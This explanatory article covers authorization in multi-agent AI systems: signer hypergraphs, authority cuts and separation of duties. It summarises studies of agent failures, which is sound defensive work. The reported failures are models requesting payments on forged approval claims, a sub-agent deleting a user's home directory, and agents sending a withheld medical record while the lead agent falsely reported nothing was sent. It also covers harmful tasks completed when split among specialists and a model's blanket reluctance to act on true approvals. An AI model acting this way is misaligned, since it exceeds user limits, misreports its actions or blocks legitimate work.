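An edge that lets the mail agent deliver a message does not authorize it to approve a payment. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system of agents with three separate structures.

| Structure | What it records | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication graph | Which agents can deliver messages to which others | The mail agent can write to the payment agent |
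| Authorization hypergraph | Which sets of signers are sufficient for each protected action | The finance director and the purchasing manager must both sign |
| Execution graph | Who can request each action, and whether the tool checks for a valid approval first | The payment agent can request a transfer, and the payment service checks the signatures |

A hypergraph is a graph in which one edge can join any number of nodes. Here, each edge is a set of signers whose joint approval is enough for an action, and an action may have several such sets. A signer is any person, service or agent that holds its own signing key. An agent can have more than one role, such as passing on messages and requesting payments.

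In the researchers' example, an employee claims a 100-dollar expense that the company has not approved, and an agent passes on a message saying that it has been approved. That agent is not in any set of signers, so its message does not help authorize the payment. If five more agents repeat the message, the payment agent still has no signature.

### The rule for a valid approval

The payment agent submits a proof, which is a collection of signed statements, and the tool accepts or rejects it in ordinary code. For an action *x* and a proof *π*, the rule is

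Verify<sub>*x*</sub>(*π*) = 1 if Bind<sub>*x*</sub>(*π*) and Fresh(*π*) hold and some *Q* in *𝒬*<sub>*x*</sub> satisfies *Q* ⊆ *S*(*π*), and 0 otherwise.

Bind checks that the signatures cover this exact claim and action, including the terms that a payment approval must specify. Fresh checks the time limits. *S*(*π*) is the set of people or services whose genuine signatures appear in the proof, and *𝒬*<sub>*x*</sub> is the collection of signer sets that suffice for *x*. The last condition therefore requires the signers to include every member of at least one of these sets.

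Suppose any two of the finance director, the purchasing manager and the controller can approve a payment. Two signatures from the director are not enough, because the rule counts each signer once. Signatures from the director and the controller fail Bind if they are on a different invoice. The model may read a description such as "signed by the finance director", but the tool ignores that text and checks the signatures.

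### The authority cut and separation of duties

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest sufficient set of signers:

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*| over all *Q* in *𝒬*<sub>*x*</sub>.

Under the researchers' assumptions, to produce a valid approval of a false claim, an attacker must compromise at least one signer if the policy requires only one, and at least two if it requires two named signers or any two of three.

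Policies with the same cut can still differ. The table uses illustrative probabilities, with each signer independently having a 1 per cent chance of being compromised and a 90 per cent chance of being available when an invoice arrives.

| Policy | Authority cut | Chance that a false approval is possible | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named signer | 1 | 1% | 90% |
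| Two named signers | 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 0.03% | 97% |

The two-of-three rule gives an attacker three pairs of managers to choose from, but it also lets the company pay its suppliers when one manager is on holiday. Because the cut is a minimum, one weak way to get a payment approved lowers it for the whole policy. If the finance director alone can approve urgent payments, the cut is one, however many signatures ordinary payments require.

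Requiring two signers is a form of separation of duties, the accounting practice mentioned earlier. In 1987, Clark and Wilson compared commercial and military computer security and argued that most businesses care more about keeping records accurate than keeping them secret. *Commercial Security* explains that they considered "separation of function" an important safeguard, which prevents any single person from carrying out certain functions or sequences of functions. Zhu and colleagues cite this work and present the cut as a way to measure such a policy, not as new cryptography.

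Separation of duties often depends on who handled the particular invoice. A clerk may enter some invoices and approve others, but must not approve one they entered. The hypergraph can express this because each payment has its own sufficient sets, so the sets for invoice 4471 can leave out whoever entered it. With one fixed list for all invoices, an agent that enters invoices and holds a signing key could supply one of the two signatures on an invoice it entered.

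### When two signatures are worth one

Requiring two managers' signatures protects the company only if each manager controls their own key and nobody else can use it or forge a signature. If both keys are on a server that an agent can read, one break-in gives an attacker both signatures. The protection also fails if an attacker can reuse old signatures or alter the verifier. Every payment must also pass through the approval gate, a property called complete mediation.

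The bound also assumes that honest signers do not sign false claims without support. This assumption can fail even if nothing is stolen. If the finance director signs because the purchasing manager already has, the second signature is not an independent check. People also approve forbidden requests by mistake, as the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did.

Agents that act as signers have a similar weakness. Three approving agents may hold separate keys but use the same model and read the same forged email. If the email persuades one of them, it will probably persuade the others, for the same reason that panels of model judges share errors. A two-of-three rule still has an authority cut of two, but the attacker needs only one convincing email. When the company counts signers, it should therefore check that their evidence is independent, as well as their keys.

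### What models request and what the gate allows

To measure how much models rely on claims of approval, Zhu and colleagues created pairs of tasks that contain the same claim, such as "the expense is approved". A record hidden from the model confirms the claim in one task and contradicts it in the other. The model can request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. It reads the same text in both tasks and cannot tell whether the claim is true, so a higher request rate means that it relies more on the message, not that it recognises true approvals.

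The researchers also recorded whether the tool carried out each request. In one study of 48 tasks, each model faced 240 cases with a false claim and invalid proof.

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The gate rejects every invalid proof, so the zeros on the right follow from the design. The requests are more informative, because a tool without a gate would have carried them out. A company that tested only GPT-5.4 or Claude might conclude that it did not need the gate, and then be unprotected after switching to another model.

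After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the true record, and it chose a safe step every time. This suggests that a refusal message should include the current state of the record, but it does not show that models can detect a false approval by themselves.

Models can detect some faults in a proof, such as an old date. In a test of ten kinds of change to the proof, only reusing an expired proof had a large effect in at least three models. It reduced requests by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama. Only the tool can detect faults in the cryptography, however carefully a model reads the proof.

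### Signs of authority in the message

A message seems more convincing when it comes from an authenticated source. In a study of 24 tasks, a message from an authenticated source with delegated authority raised requests based on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 points for Nemotron, compared with an unsigned message. Requests based on true claims rose by similar amounts, and the difference between the two stayed within about 4 points. The authenticated message made the models more willing to act, but no better at acting only on real approvals. The other models failed the study's validity checks. The design also cannot separate the effect of a verified identity from that of delegated authority.

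A later study of 60 tasks varied what accompanied the claim. No tool carried out the actions, so the table shows only how often each model requested the action after a false claim.

| Added to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words asserting authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
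| Expired or out-of-scope credentials | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Claims of authority made no difference here, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless. Claude never requested the action, and Llama almost always requested it even when the message had no authority claim or signature, which left little or no room for an increase.

Nemotron's results are harder to explain, because it acted most often when the message included irrelevant metadata and stopped acting when the source had a verified identity. In the verified case, its requests based on true claims also fell to zero, so it had become more cautious rather than better informed. A developer who adds a "verified" label to messages cannot assume that a model will interpret it as intended. GPT-5.4 is missing from the table because the researchers did not complete its pilot.

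### How models respond to signer policies

Another study varied the signing policy and the number of compromised signers. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the validity checks. Claude made no requests based on false claims until enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof. It then requested the action in 40 per cent of cases when one signer was required and 33.3 per cent when two named signers were required. Nemotron made requests in 40 to 50 per cent of cases even when no signer was compromised. A gate would have stopped the requests Nemotron made when no signer was compromised, but it would have accepted Claude's because they came with valid proofs.

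Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action on only 3.3 per cent of false claims backed by two compromised signers. But it also acted on only 0.8 per cent of true approvals, so the low rate reflects a general reluctance to act. A company could not use such a system to pay its suppliers. This reluctance would not matter in the invoice graph, because Pay is ordinary code and can send the money whenever the proof is valid.

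A further test of the cut produced an exact result, but only for Llama. The model carried out none of the actions based on false claims when too few signers were compromised, and all of them when enough were. It also completed every task with a true claim. The researchers excluded Claude and Nemotron because, in the pilot, both gave correctly formatted answers but failed the checks on behaviour. They acknowledge that these checks could exclude cautious models. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism works with a selected model, but not that the cut holds for models in general. It also confirms that a gate will let a false payment through once an attacker has compromised enough signers.

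The researchers tried to combine all three structures in one experiment but discarded it after finding badly formatted messages from the agents in the middle, so their evidence comes from separate tests of each structure. All the tasks were synthetic, so the percentages do not estimate how often companies' agents make such mistakes.

### Rewritten messages and the route they take

The number of agents that relay a message should matter little if the payment agent reads the same words. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 120 tasks and four models, changing the route while keeping the final message fixed. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined in advance as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero. The route may still have a smaller effect.

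When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. In one comparison of two routes, the share of false claims that led to a completed action was 33.3 percentage points lower on one route for GPT-5.4, 16.7 points lower for Claude, 6.7 points higher for Llama and unchanged for Nemotron. Ten of 27 comparisons met the criterion for a large effect, but no single effect appeared in three or more models. At least 97.5 per cent of valid proofs arrived intact, so lost proofs cannot explain most of these differences. The routes differed in several ways besides length, so the study does not show that longer routes are more dangerous.

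The mail agent can therefore summarise an email for the payment agent, but it should pass on a signed approval unchanged or, as with a test result, send a reference to the original.

### Authority lost through delegation

An agent can also go beyond what a user authorized when nobody has made a false claim. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a second agent working under Codex deleted most of the user's home directory.

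The researchers built 600 office tasks to study this problem. Each includes work the user wants done and actions the user has reserved for explicit approval. In one task, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval, but they also have a tool that issues the payments. Nobody plants instructions or tries to deceive the agents.

The tests compared one agent working alone, peers that could hand work to each other, and trees in which supervisors delegated work to other agents. The results are averages over five models.

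| Structure | Tasks where agents carried out a reserved action | Tasks with all required steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Tree with one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Tree with two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Tree with three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level of supervisors adds only half a percentage point of completed work but about 8 points of unauthorised actions, so most companies would be better off without it.

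In one run, a school had requested a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anything left the clinic. The lead agent told a supervisor not to send the record. The supervisor then handed the work to two other agents with an empty message, and each sent the record to the school. The lead agent then told the user that nothing had been sent.

Trees that mixed strong and cheap models did especially badly. In trees made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents carried out reserved actions in 1.0 per cent of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the delegated work, the figure was 24.9 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for Nano alone. Sol often weakened or omitted the user's restriction when it restated a task, but other copies of Sol usually avoided the reserved actions anyway. The published all-Sol percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests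 that this system ran on 200 tasks rather than 600, but the difference is still large.

Lost restrictions do not explain all the violations. With Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level tree, agents carried out reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the model that judged the handoffs found a lost restriction in only 1.3 per cent. Either the judge missed many losses, or most of these agents received the restriction and ignored it. The single agent's prompt made it responsible for "staying within what the user asked for", while agents at the bottom of a tree were told to complete their task "end-to-end". Three-level trees also made about nine to thirteen times as many tool calls as a single agent, which gave them more chances to overstep. The experiment therefore shows that these hierarchies are risky as built, but not how much of the risk comes from delegation itself.

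Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In the first, a separate model uses the user's original request to mark each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. The system stores these rules outside the team of agents and checks every tool call against them. In the second, each agent passes a set of rules to the next, and code prevents any agent from loosening them.

Passing the rules along almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the required calls and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The agents could not predict what later steps would need, so they tightened the rules too much. Checking against the original request reduced completion by only 1.6 points on average. In the mixed team of Sol and Nano, it cut unauthorised actions from 12.5 to 2.0 per cent across all multi-agent structures. Most of the remaining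 unauthorised actions occurred because the test automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers recalculated the results as if every confirmation had been refused, at most 0.1 per cent of tasks contained an unauthorised action.

The stronger defence still relies on a model to interpret the user's request. For payments, the company already knows the rule, so its developers can write it in code and avoid that source of error.

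### Harmful requests divided among specialists

Dividing a task among agents can also hide a user's bad intentions from them. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful tasks to different arrangements of agents. Most of their detailed results are for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
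|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists who can all talk to each other | 7.0% | 20.6% |

With a coordinator and only two specialists, the figure for browser tasks rose to 38 per cent. The researchers suggest that a specialist told only to click a button or fill in a field has too little context to recognise the harm. Each agent in the fully connected group could read the whole request, which may explain why that group refused more browser tasks. But it also completed more than twice as many harmful coding tasks as a single agent, so seeing the whole request did not always help.

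Stronger safety training appears to reduce the problem. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of harmful browser tasks when the researchers varied the agents' roles, and none of the harmful coding tasks. In a 2026 summary on the forum LessWrong, Hagag and colleagues report that letting the agents share their memory helped in one of six combinations of arrangement and environment, made no difference in one and made results modestly worse in four. They have no theory that predicts these effects, and advise developers to test each system separately.

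The browser results agree with MasDrift that supervisors can be riskier than peers, but in the coding results the coordinator was the safest of the three group arrangements. In MasDrift, the agents break a limit set by an honest user, whereas in the experiments by Hagag and colleagues, the user wants the harm. In that case, neither checking each action against the original request nor asking the user for approval would help. The company needs a second signer who is independent of whoever made the request, as separation of duties requires.

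### Authentic, authorised and true

Even a correctly signed and unaltered approval may rest on a false claim. For example, the purchasing manager might sign a statement that a delivery arrived and the company should pay for it, when nothing was delivered.

| Property | What it means for this statement | How the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The purchasing manager's key signed it | Verify the signature |
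| Authorised | The manager, with any other required signers, may approve this payment | Compare the signers and terms with the policy |
| True | The goods arrived | Consult the warehouse's delivery record or count the goods |

If the manager is colluding with the supplier, or believed a forged delivery note, the statement is authentic and authorised but false. It still passes the verification rule, which doesn't include a check of the warehouse. A true statement can also become false if the goods go back to the supplier before the approval expires.

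The manager's statement combines a decision to pay with a claim that the goods arrived. An authorised person makes the decision by signing, so the signature is the right evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the goods arrived. The company should therefore have managers sign for decisions and have the payment service look up facts wherever a record exists. In the invoice graph, the match step checks the delivery record, and the payment service should check it again just before sending the money.

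The record must be independent of the people and agents who want the payment. If the purchasing manager can edit the delivery record, the lookup only returns the manager's own claim. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover attacks on the underlying record. They suggest combining verified sources, approvals for specific actions and independent checks of the facts, but they have not tested this.

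Records can also be wrong. *Commercial Security* presents Clark and Wilson's argument that a company can check its records by counting its stock and comparing its ledgers with the money it holds. A monthly stock count may reveal a false delivery only after the company has paid the supplier, but the company can then stop the next payment and identify who signed.

Some facts have no convenient record. If a consultant bills the company for advice, no warehouse record can confirm that the advice was given. A second manager who has read only the invoice adds little evidence. The employee who received the advice is a better second signer because they can compare the bill with what the consultant did.
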